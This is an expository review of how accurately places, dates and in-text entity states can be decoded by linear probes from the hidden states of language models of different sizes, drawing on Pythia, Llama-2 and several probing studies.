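# Model Size and How Accurately World Facts Can Be Read from a Language Model's Hidden States

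## Model size, hidden states and linear probes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Training adjusts its millions or billions of weights until its predictions fit a large corpus. Although the network is trained only on text, researchers can recover facts about the world from its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. For example, they can estimate a town's latitude and longitude, or the year a historical figure died, from the hidden states the network computes when it processes the name. They do this with a linear probe, a regression that predicts the latitude or the year from the hidden states.

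World facts can usually be read more accurately from larger models than from smaller ones, but it is less clear why. A model with ten times the weights also has longer hidden-state vectors and usually more layers. Longer vectors give the regression more input features, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

The models are transformers, like most current language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Titicaca" might become three or four tokens). The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. The network adds each step's output to the vector it already had.

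The hidden state of a token is its vector after a given layer. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi et al., 2025) denotes the vector of token *i* at layer ℓ by xᵢ(ℓ), where layer 0 is the initial embedding lookup. This vector is also called the residual stream, because each layer adds to a running sum. A token has one hidden state per layer, so a four-token name in a 32-layer model has 128 vectors to choose from, not counting those at layer 0.

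### Parameter count, width and depth

Width is the number of entries in the hidden state, and it is the same at every layer. Depth is the number of layers. To compare layers between models of different depth, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the total. For example, layer 20 of 32 and layer 50 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.625. The parameter count is the number of trained weights, and "size" means this count throughout.

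A model's parameter count depends mainly on its width and depth. In a standard layer of width *d*, attention has four weight matrices of size *d* × *d*, and the feed-forward step has two of size *d* × 4*d*. Each layer therefore has 12*d*² weights, and a model of *L* layers has 12*Ld*², leaving aside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back). Doubling the depth doubles this count, while doubling the width quadruples it. For a model with 36 layers and a width of 5,120, the formula gives 11.325 billion weights. The Pythia model with those dimensions has 11.327 billion, also without embeddings.

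Most comparisons across model size use two model families. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built one of them, Pythia, for this purpose. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public English corpus in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens each, and published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. They also trained a second set of these models on a version of the corpus with near-duplicates removed.

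Meta built Llama-2 to perform well, a different aim from Pythia's. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained each size on 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times Pythia's amount, from a mix of public sources that they do not itemise. They sampled the most factual sources more heavily to increase the models' knowledge, which matters a good deal when probing for facts. The 70B model differs from the 7B and 13B models in more than size. It uses a more efficient form of attention and was trained at half their learning rate.

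| Model | Parameter count (without embeddings) | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 160 million (85 million) | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million (302 million) | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion (0.81 billion) | 16 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion (1.21 billion) | 24 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion (2.52 billion) | 32 | 2,560 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion (6.44 billion) | 32 | 4,096 |
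| Pythia-12B | 12 billion (11.33 billion) | 36 | 5,120 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 |

The Pythia rows come from Biderman and colleagues, who advise measuring size by the parameter count without embeddings; in the smallest models, embeddings make up a large part of the total. The Llama-2 dimensions come from *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), and *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists the same dimensions for the 7B and 70B models. Llama-2 took most of its architecture from the first Llama generation, and its 7B and 13B dimensions match those given for that generation in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023).

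From Pythia-160M to Pythia-12B, the parameter count without embeddings grows 133-fold, while the width grows less than sevenfold and the depth threefold. Width and depth do not always increase together. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M but has eight fewer layers. Pythia-1.4B is as wide as Pythia-1B and has 50% more layers, which account for all its extra weights. From Pythia-2.8B to Pythia-6.9B, the width grows but the depth stays at 32 layers. Llama-2-70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, with twice the width and two and a half times the depth.

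Some models from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B, have the same width and depth, so a probe on either has the same number of inputs. If the two probes score differently, the cause must be the models' training or finer details of their design.

### How a linear probe works

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes probing as training a small predictor on the internal vectors of a network that has already been trained and is kept fixed. The predictor takes these vectors as inputs and predicts a property with known labels. Belinkov traces the idea to 2015 work on static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context.

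Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, describe a method for reading places and dates from hidden states. They start from a list of names with known coordinates or years. Their world list has 39,585 places, including Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. They run each name through the model, sometimes after a short prompt, and save the hidden state of the name's last token at every layer. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole name.

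For one layer, the saved vectors form a table **A** with a row for each of *n* names and a column for each of the *d* entries of the hidden state. A second table, **Y**, holds the true answers: latitude and longitude in two columns, or a year in one. The probe is a table of coefficients **W** that makes **AW** as close as possible to **Y**. Gurnee and Tegmark fit it by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution has a closed form:

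W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

A case with one input shows the effect of λ. Suppose the hidden state has a single entry, with values 1, 2 and 3 for three places, and the targets are 2, 4 and 6. Then AᵀY is 28 and AᵀA is 14. Without a penalty the coefficient is 28/14 = 2, a perfect fit. With λ = 14 it falls to 28/(14 + 14) = 1, which fits the training names worse. The penalty is useful because an unpenalised regression with thousands of inputs can fit chance patterns in its training names, and shrinking the coefficients reduces this overfitting. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, predicting the target for each training name from a fit to all the others and keeping the λ that predicts best. They do not use the test names to choose λ.

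The last step is to apply **W** to the hidden states of names that were not used to train the probe. Small mistakes in how these names are chosen or worded can inflate the score. For example, a probe trained on some of New York University's buildings can easily locate the others, so Gurnee and Tegmark keep all the buildings of one complex on the same side of the split. They do the same with the works of each artist. They also change "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token is not the name of a state.

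A probe for a category, such as whether a box in a story is empty, works the same way but uses a linear classifier instead of the regression and is usually scored by accuracy.

### Scoring a probe

Fidelity, the closeness of a probe's predictions to the truth on held-out items, has several measures, and they do not always agree.

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a forecaster who always gives the average. Take four people who died in 1600, 1700, 1800 and 1900. The average is 1750, and the squared distances from it add up to 50,000. A probe that predicts 1620, 1690, 1830 and 1860 is wrong by 20, 10, 30 and 40 years, so its squared errors add up to 3,000 and R² is 1 − 3,000/50,000 = 0.94. The unexplained share of the variance is 1 − R², here 0.06, and it is often the better number for comparing good probes. A rise in R² from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the unexplained share, while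 a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 reduces it by only a tenth. On held-out items, R² can fall below zero if the probe does worse than the average.

Spearman's rank correlation measures only how well the order of the predictions matches the true order. The predictions above have the four deaths in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. It would also be 1 for a probe that predicted 1740, 1745, 1755 and 1760, even though that probe's R² is only 0.135. Swapping only the two middle people would lower the rank correlation to 0.8. For places, Gurnee and Tegmark average it over latitude and longitude.

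Gurnee and Tegmark use proximity error because a 500 km error is far worse for a city on the US East Coast than for one in Siberia. A target's proximity error is the fraction of entities whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Suppose a probe's predictions for Boston and a Siberian town are both off by 500 km, in a test with 10,000 places. If 400 other predictions fall within 500 km of Boston, its proximity error is 0.04. If only 20 fall within 500 km of the Siberian town, its proximity error is 0.002. Lower values are better, and random predictions average 0.5.

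### Decodable, represented, used

A high score invites three different claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim a successful probe can support is that the information is decodable, meaning that a linear formula can extract it from the hidden state. Even this claim needs a baseline. Belinkov reports several studies in which probes recovered much information from networks with random weights. He also describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave a probe randomly assigned labels that it could learn only by memorising. They counted only the difference between its scores on the real and random labels as evidence. This difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for more flexible ones, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

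A stronger claim is that the model itself represents the property. Gurnee and Tegmark give the standard example of a probe succeeding when that claim is false. In their example, a model's hidden state records only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could give the direction for France a weight of about 46, the direction for Kenya a weight of about 0, and so on for other countries, and it would then predict a reasonably accurate latitude for every town. The probe would have learned the latitudes from its training labels, while the model represented only country membership. Holding out whole countries during the fit (a block holdout) can distinguish this case from one where the model represents latitude, since a probe cannot learn a weight for a country missing from its training data.

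The strongest claim is that the model uses the information when it predicts text. A probe score cannot establish this, because the probe is trained after the model and does not affect its output. Belinkov cites experiments in which a probe learned to predict a property that was irrelevant to the original model's task. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the network.

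Gurnee and Tegmark tested on a small scale whether a model uses this information. In layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, they found a neuron whose activity correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model three sentences, about a song, a film and a book, that broke off after "was written in 19". Holding the neuron at different fixed values changed the predicted decade in all three. Switching off a neuron that tracks location hurt the model's predictions most in passages about geography, and in half of the ten worst-affected passages the next word was "Europe". This is decent evidence that the model uses something close to what the probes find, but it comes only from the 7B model, so it doesn't show whether larger models use such information more.

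Models' answers to factual questions are another kind of evidence, and for Llama-2 the effect of size depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues gave the models 3,070 factual questions with nine or ten options each and found almost no gain from size, with 57.9% correct at 7B and 13B and 58.7% at 70B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answer in their own words, Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 72.1% at 7B to 79.6% at 13B and 87.6% at 70B when the prompt included five worked examples.

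Comparing probe scores across model sizes directly tests only the first claim, about decodability. According to Belinkov, a probe's score depends on the original model, the data it trained on, the probe, and the labelled examples. Across the Pythia models, the training data and labelled examples can stay the same, but the probe can't. It needs one coefficient per entry of the hidden state for each target, which means 768 on Pythia-160M and 5,120 on Pythia-12B. A better score for the larger model therefore shows that a probe with more coefficients predicts the targets better from a longer vector. It doesn't show that the larger model has anything more like a map. The larger model might only distinguish provinces where the smaller one distinguishes countries, and that alone would raise its probe's score.

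## Decoding places and dates from models of different sizes

In an early study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested whether larger language models hold more geographic information, using models that are tiny by current standards. They collected the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and of 249 countries and territories. They put each name into short sentences such as "She moved to X", averaged the name's hidden states over the last four layers, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. Two of their models, BERT and RoBERTa, came in a smaller version (12 layers, width 768) and a larger one (24 layers, width 1,024). Both are encoders, which read text in both directions and learn by filling in missing words. Their third model, GPT-2, is a decoder, which reads text from left to right, as Pythia and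 Llama-2 do.

Liétard and colleagues scored each probe by how much it reduced the average error, in kilometres, relative to a probe fitted on shuffled coordinates. A probe with an average error of 4,000 km would score 0.5 if the shuffled version's error were 8,000 km. On cities, the linear probe's score rose from 0.454 for the smaller BERT to 0.555 for the larger one, and from 0.398 to 0.466 for RoBERTa. GPT-2 scored 0.364. Only the larger BERT scored higher than Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors, which scored 0.498. Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is accurate enough to identify the continent but little more. They concluded that language models encode limited geographic information and that the larger models do best.

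Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the "limited" results to model size. These models had at most 345 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than Llama-2-70B. The probes were also trained on fewer places, about 2,800 cities compared with more than 31,000 training places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset.

### Six datasets and nine models

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, three for space and three for time.

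| Dataset | Names | Contents | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Populated places, natural features and structures | Latitude and longitude |
| USA | 29,997 | Cities, counties, postcodes, colleges and landmarks in the 48 contiguous states | Latitude and longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Schools, churches, transport facilities, public housing | Latitude and longitude |
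| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | Year of death |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | Songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, with their creators | Release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 | Publication date |

The datasets were filtered to remove names that a model was unlikely to know. World places, songs, films and books were included only if their Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures are the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, with fame estimated roughly from each person's Wikidata number. The headlines come only from the first ten pages of the print edition and from desks that cover current events. The list of world places leans towards English-speaking countries because it draws on English Wikipedia, and it includes far more railway stations from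 the United Kingdom than from any other country.

Gurnee and Tegmark then ran the names through Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B and through Pythia at 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and fitted a probe at every layer for each of the six datasets. Scores rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models gave more accurate probes. Llama-2 scored far above Pythia, and they suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on much more text. They published exact scores only for Llama-2. The table gives R² on held-out names for linear probes 60% of the way through each model's layers.

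| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| USA | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Scores rise with each increase in model size in every row, but some of the increases are small, and Gurnee and Tegmark give no confidence intervals for them. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) partially checked these results by repeating the measurement on the same places and historical figures. His probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, each about 0.01 below the published value. The agreement is good, but it also means that a second run can shift a score by almost as much as the 0.015 difference between 7B and 13B on world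 places. The differences between 7B and 70B are more reliable.

Barenholtz also reported errors in kilometers and years. On the roughly 6,000 test places that have an entry in a set of Wikipedia-based vectors, the median error was about 760 km for Llama-2-7B and about 1,190 km for Pythia-2.8B. For year of death, which spanned nearly 2,800 years, the median error was 95 years for Llama-2-7B and 133 years for Pythia-2.8B. An R² near 0.9 on the world dataset can therefore accompany typical errors of hundreds of kilometers.

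Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that larger models hold more information about places and dates, rather than just storing the same information in a form that suits a linear probe. They repeated the test with a nonlinear probe, a network with one layer of 256 neurons, which can pick up patterns that a linear regression misses. Across the six datasets and three models, this probe never raised R² by more than 0.02, and in half of the 18 cases it did worse than the linear probe. It also gave higher scores for larger models on every dataset. The 7B model could still hold the missing information in a form that this probe couldn't find.

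These scores barely changed when the prompt asked for the latitude and longitude before giving the place, or when it hinted that the place was in New York. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

### Obscure names leave the most room

In absolute terms, headlines gain most from 7B to 70B (0.182), followed by New York City (0.140), and world places gain least (0.030). The gains differ partly because the datasets start at different levels. The 7B model already explains 88% of the variance in the positions of world places, so a larger model could add at most 12 points. It explains 22% for New York City, where a larger model could add up to 78 points.

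The starting points differ largely because some names are much better known than others. A corpus of trillions of tokens mentions Los Angeles often and in many contexts, so even a modest model can learn roughly where it is. The Borden Avenue Bridge, an entry on the New York list, must come up far less often. Gurnee and Tegmark expected New York to score worst for this reason. They also noted that the largest model's lead over the others is greatest on New York, and took this as a sign that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

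The 70B model's higher score for New York City is weak evidence that it knows the city better, because place names themselves contain a lot of information about location. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted coordinates without a language model, using only counts of the two- to four-character fragments in each name. This reached an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York City (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37). The 7B model's New York score of 0.219 is below that interval, and the 70B model's score of 0.359 is inside it. Names on the New York list often contain a borough or a number, and the probe uses only the hidden state of the name's last token, which may carry little of the earlier wording in a small model. The 70B model might just carry more of that wording forward. For world and US places, the published scores are well above the spelling-based scores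 at all three model sizes.

A dataset's R² at 7B doesn't determine how much it gains in a larger model. Between 7B and 70B, R² rises from 0.785 to 0.835 for historical figures and from 0.788 to 0.885 for entertainment (songs, films and books), about twice the gain. Both datasets are filtered for fame, so obscurity can't easily explain the difference.

For world places, R² rises with model size, but proximity error, averaged country by country, is 0.071 at 7B, 0.068 at 13B and 0.071 at 70B. On the other five datasets, the 70B model has the lowest proximity error. A few very large errors, such as placing a town on the wrong continent, weigh much more heavily in R² than in average proximity error. The 70B model may therefore make fewer such errors on world places without arranging neighbouring places more accurately. The two measures also weight places differently, because the country average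 gives a small country as much weight as the United States.

Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that a model represents a place by its nearest reference points at several levels of detail, such as continents, countries and regions. They think a larger model would have more reference points and finer levels, perhaps down to neighbourhoods, and would match names to them more reliably. They did not test this.

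### How fast the unexplained variance falls

For scores that start from such different levels, the fairer comparison is the fraction of the unexplained variance that disappears as the model grows. If the unexplained variance *u* follows a power law in the parameter count *N*, then

u = c · N^(−α)

where *c* is a constant for each dataset and α measures how quickly size pays off. Dividing the 7B value by the 70B value removes *c*. Because the two models differ tenfold in size, the ratio equals 10^α, and α is its base-10 logarithm. For world places, *u* is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 at 7B and 1 − 0.911 = 0.089 at 70B. The ratio is 1.34, and α is about 0.13.

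| Dataset | Unexplained at 7B | Unexplained at 70B | Exponent α | R² at 13B, from the power law | R² at 13B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.119 | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| USA | 0.201 | 0.136 | 0.17 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| New York City | 0.781 | 0.641 | 0.09 | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Historical figures | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.11 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Entertainment | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.27 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
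| Headlines | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.23 | 0.623 | 0.645 |

No published source gives these exponents. They come from simple arithmetic on Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for the smallest and largest of three models. The 70B model also differs from the smaller ones in its attention mechanism and learning rate, so the change may not be due to parameter count alone.

By this measure, entertainment improves fastest and New York City slowest, despite New York City's large absolute gain. Because the exponents are all small, halving the unexplained variance would take about 14 times as many parameters for entertainment, about 240 times as many for world places and more than 3,000 times as many for New York City. The last two figures extrapolate far beyond any model in the series, so they show only how slow the measured rate is.

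The 13B model is a modest test of the power law because it wasn't used to fit the exponents. The law's predictions are within 0.006 of the measured R² on three datasets and off by up to 0.022 on the others. For New York City, the error is larger than the measured gain from 7B to 13B, which is 0.018. The exponent for entertainment also rises from 0.14 between 7B and 13B to 0.31 between 13B and 70B, while the exponent for headlines falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Three models are too few to tell whether these changes are real curvature or noise.

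Adjusting for Garg's spelling baseline does not change the exponents. He rescales each score so that the baseline counts as 0 and a perfect prediction as 1. On that scale, Llama-2 scores about 0.69 on world places at 7B and 0.77 at 70B. The rescaling divides the unexplained variance of both models by the same number, so the ratio between the two variances, and therefore α, stays the same.

### Smaller models and other families

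Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the comparison to smaller models and other types of model, including encoders. They used nearly all of Gurnee and Tegmark's world list (39,504 names) and kept the same 20% of names for testing. Their prompt was "Where is X in the world?", and they took the hidden state of the last token of the name. In a decoder, only "Where is" and the name itself can influence that hidden state, because the rest of the question comes later, while an encoder reads the whole question. They fitted a ridge regression on each layer and reported the best layer for each model.

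Their decoders came from six families: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, the multilingual mGPT and Llama-2. R² rose with size across them. They give exact values for four Pythia models:

| Model | R² | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.553 | 0.447 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.679 | 0.321 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.750 | 0.250 |

A probe can still recover a crude world map from Pythia-14M, which has a fifth of the parameters of the smallest model in the original Pythia suite. Geography is present at every model size in this range. The score for Pythia-2.8B is close to the 0.74 that Barenholtz measured on the same model with the bare name as input and a different way of choosing the layer.

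The same calculation as before gives an exponent of about 0.18 between Pythia-14M and Pythia-2.8B, somewhat above the 0.13 for world places in Llama-2. Between neighbouring models in the table, it rises from 0.16 to 0.18 to 0.24, so each step removes at least as large a share of the remaining error, relative to its increase in size, as the one before. The gains in R² still shrink, from 0.21 to 0.13 to 0.07, partly because the sizes get closer together and R² cannot exceed 1.

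Size is a poor guide to accuracy when the models come from different families. Godey and colleagues also tested the encoders BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, and found that scores again rose with size and that encoders did about as well as decoders of similar size. The exception was BERT, whose large version, with 336 million parameters, matched Pythia-1B, which has three times as many. Liétard and colleagues had also found BERT ahead of RoBERTa, using other cities and another kind of linear regression, so the difference between the two is probably stable. Godey and colleagues call BERT's lead unexpected and don't explain it. BERT learned mostly from Wikipedia, the source of the place names, but this may not explain its lead, because RoBERTa's training text also included Wikipedia.

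Multilingual models did worse than others of their size. The encoder XLM-R fell behind its counterparts, and mGPT was slightly behind Pythia. A multilingual model has to divide its capacity among many languages, which may outweigh the benefit of training on text that should describe more of the world. Godey and colleagues did not test this explanation.

To check whether longer vectors alone explained the gains, they duplicated the features of each hidden state, which slightly lowered the scores.

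### Unequal errors across countries

Godey and colleagues then asked whether predictions improve equally across the world as models grow. For the Pythia models, they averaged the squared error of the predicted coordinates by continent. The error fell on every continent as model size increased, but the gap between the continents with the lowest and highest error did not narrow significantly.

They quantified this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Each country's average error takes the place of a person's income. The coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences in error between every pair of countries, counting each pair once, divided by the number of countries times the sum of all their errors. It is 0 when every country has the same error and approaches 1 when a single country has all of it.

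Inequality between countries can grow even when the error falls for each of them. Suppose a small model has errors of 100 for one country and 300 for another. The difference is 200 and the sum is 400, so the Gini coefficient is 200/(2 × 400) = 0.25. If a larger model has errors of 50 and 250, the difference is still 200 but the sum is 300, so the coefficient rises to 0.33. It rises because the first country's error fell by half and the second's by only a sixth.

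The pattern was similar for Pythia, where the Gini coefficient rose with model size across both countries and continents. Godey and colleagues concluded that larger models are more geographically biased. This result is about relative inequality. Accuracy doesn't fall on any continent as models get larger, but the regions where it was already high get a larger share of the improvement.

Predicted locations are poor for Oceania, South Asia and South America, and errors are smallest around the latitudes of North America and Europe. To look for the cause, Godey and colleagues searched 3.5 million documents from the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, for exact matches of country names. They counted countries instead of individual places because place names are too ambiguous. For instance, the Swiss town of Fully would match every use of the English word "fully". The search found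 15 million matches, covering 98% of the countries in the dataset.

Errors were smaller for places in countries whose names occurred more often in the text. The correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not statistically significant. A place's population had no such relation to its error, even though the names of populous countries occurred more often (the correlation between a country's population and its count was 0.52). Southern places had larger errors than northern ones, and this relation weakened slowly as model size increased.

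This supports the explanation for the low scores on obscure names, but only at the level of countries. It does not show that an individual town is easier to place when the corpus mentions it more often. Godey and colleagues also did not examine whether the probe's training data could explain the result instead. A disproportionate number of the training names come from Britain and North America, so the probe will tend to fit these regions best, whatever the language model has learned. A fair test would train the probe on the same number of places from every country.

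### Newer model families

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's size comparison, which used tens of thousands of names, on Llama-3, Qwen, Gemma or OLMo. The evidence that places and dates can be read more accurately from larger models therefore comes from models released in 2023 or earlier.

The closest thing to a replication shows no clear effect of model size. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude on 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 for all of them. Averaged over latitude and longitude, it was 0.60 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.48 for Qwen3-32B. For the Llama-3 models, it was 0.61 at 1B, 0.50 at 3B, 0.55 at 8B and 0.62 at 70B. It rose for Gemma-2, from 0.54 at 9B to 0.64 at 27B,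 but that compares only two sizes.

This test could easily miss an effect as large as the one seen in Llama-2, because it used only 45 cities. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe learned from 36 cities and predicted the remaining nine, using hidden states with up to thousands of entries. Scores from so few examples are very noisy, and within a single model the R² for latitude and the R² for longitude could differ by as much as 0.18. The low scores also don't show that these models know less geography than Llama-2-7B, since the Llama-2-7B probe had hundreds of times as many training examples. Wu and colleagues used the test to check that every model contains a linear map of the world, and it is adequate for that, since probes trained on shuffled labels scored near zero.

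Size does affect how well newer models answer direct questions about places. *GPSBench* (2026) tests how well models associate GPS coordinates with places. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy at naming the country rose from 59.4% at 8B to 63.4% at 14B, 73.2% at 30B and 86.5% at 235B. Accuracy for provinces rose from 26.4% to 52.5% over the same range. Accuracy for cities never passed 3%, and the best of the 14 models tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached only 23.0%. The larger Qwen3 models therefore have more geographic knowledge that they can use, most of it fairly coarse. However, the benchmark measures answers, and a model's hidden states can contain information that it doesn't use when answering.

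Other recent work addresses the same questions without comparing sizes in this way. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses Gurnee and Tegmark's entertainment and US data to look for curved structures in the hidden states, but only in Llama-2-7B. *The Other Mind* (2025) covers Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and finds differences between small and large Llama models, but its probes concern how a model represents distances between years given as numbers, not whether it knows facts such as when someone died. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered the order of dates and places from commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They had access to these models only through the providers' interfaces and did not compare them by parameter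 count.

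## Decoding the state of entities in a text from models of different sizes

A model can learn a town's coordinates during training and store them in its weights, because they are the same in every text. But the contents of a box vary from story to story, and a sentence about removing a jar can change them partway through. A changeable fact like this is an entity state, and the association between an entity and its attribute in a given text is a binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, argue that because the text creates the binding, a model must hold it in its hidden states and not in its weights.

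Decoding a box's contents from a passage avoids some of the complications of decoding geography. A box's name doesn't hint at its contents the way a place name hints at a region. When the pairings change from passage to passage, a probe also can't learn the answers from its training labels, as it could by learning one latitude per country. But the right answer usually appears in the passage, so a probe can succeed by picking up that word even if the model didn't track what happened to the object. Size might also help for a different reason. Extra weights can store more facts about towns, while decoding a box's contents depends on how well the network combines the sentences in the passage.

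### The first state probes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) introduced this kind of probe with two small models, BART-base (139 million parameters) and T5-base (220 million). Each combines an encoder with a decoder that writes text. In one dataset, Alchemy, each passage lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other, TextWorld, consists of transcripts of a text adventure game. They fine-tuned each model to continue these texts, froze the encoder and trained a probe on its hidden states.

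For Alchemy, they wrote each candidate fact as a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", ran it through the same encoder and averaged the hidden states into one vector. They also averaged the hidden states of the words that described the beaker at the start of the passage. The probe maps the beaker's vector linearly into the space of the candidate vectors and predicts the candidate with the largest dot product. The table gives the percentage of entities for which the probe got every fact right, and the percentage of passages for which it got every entity right.

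| Encoder or baseline | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, pretrained only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
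| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

A score of 75% on Alchemy is only about 10 points above the 64.9% from a network with random weights. The random network scores this high because most beakers keep their original contents, and even a random network passes on the words that describe those contents. The full models have a clearer advantage when scored on whole states, and most of that advantage comes from pretraining on general text. Without pretraining, the scores stay close to those of the random network.

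The BART probe was wrong much more often for beakers that had changed (44.6%) than for untouched ones (13.3%). Assuming that nothing changed would get every changed beaker wrong, so the hidden states must carry some information about the updates. The probe's 55% success rate on changed beakers may exaggerate how much, because the probe predicted "empty" too often, which will sometimes be right after a drain instruction.

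A linear probe may also miss much of the information in these encoders' hidden states. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to generate the final state from the encoder's hidden states, it got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. For places and dates in Llama-2, by contrast, Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe did almost no better than their linear one. But a full decoder is far more powerful than that nonlinear probe and could do some of the reasoning itself.

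Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They encoded two passages with the same starting beakers, the first ending with the first beaker drained and the second with the second beaker drained. They then copied the second beaker's hidden states from the second encoding into the first, so that the result should represent both beakers as empty. With this combined encoding, 57.7% of BART's generated instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with at most about 20% for either original encoding. For T5, the share was 75.4%, compared with at most 37.9%.

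T5 did better than BART on all four measures, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the models also differ in training text and depth. The method doesn't apply directly to Pythia and Llama, which are decoder-only. An encoder reads the whole passage at once, so it can record a beaker's final contents at the beaker's first mention. In a decoder-only model, the first mention can't reflect later instructions, so a probe has to read a later token.

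### Binding vectors in Pythia and LLaMA

Feng and Steinhardt studied binding, the way a model links a name to its attributes, in decoder-only models by intervening on the hidden states instead of using probes. In a typical passage, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model marks each pair with a shared tag by adding one vector to the hidden states of the name and another to those of the country. Both vectors depend only on whether the pair comes first or second. To answer the question, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

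To test this, they estimated the difference between the second pair's tag and the first pair's by averaging over 500 samples. They then added the difference to the first country's hidden states and subtracted it from the second's, which should make the model place Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original pairing was at least 99% before the change and at most 3% after it. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping them on both names and countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected, because the tags matched again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

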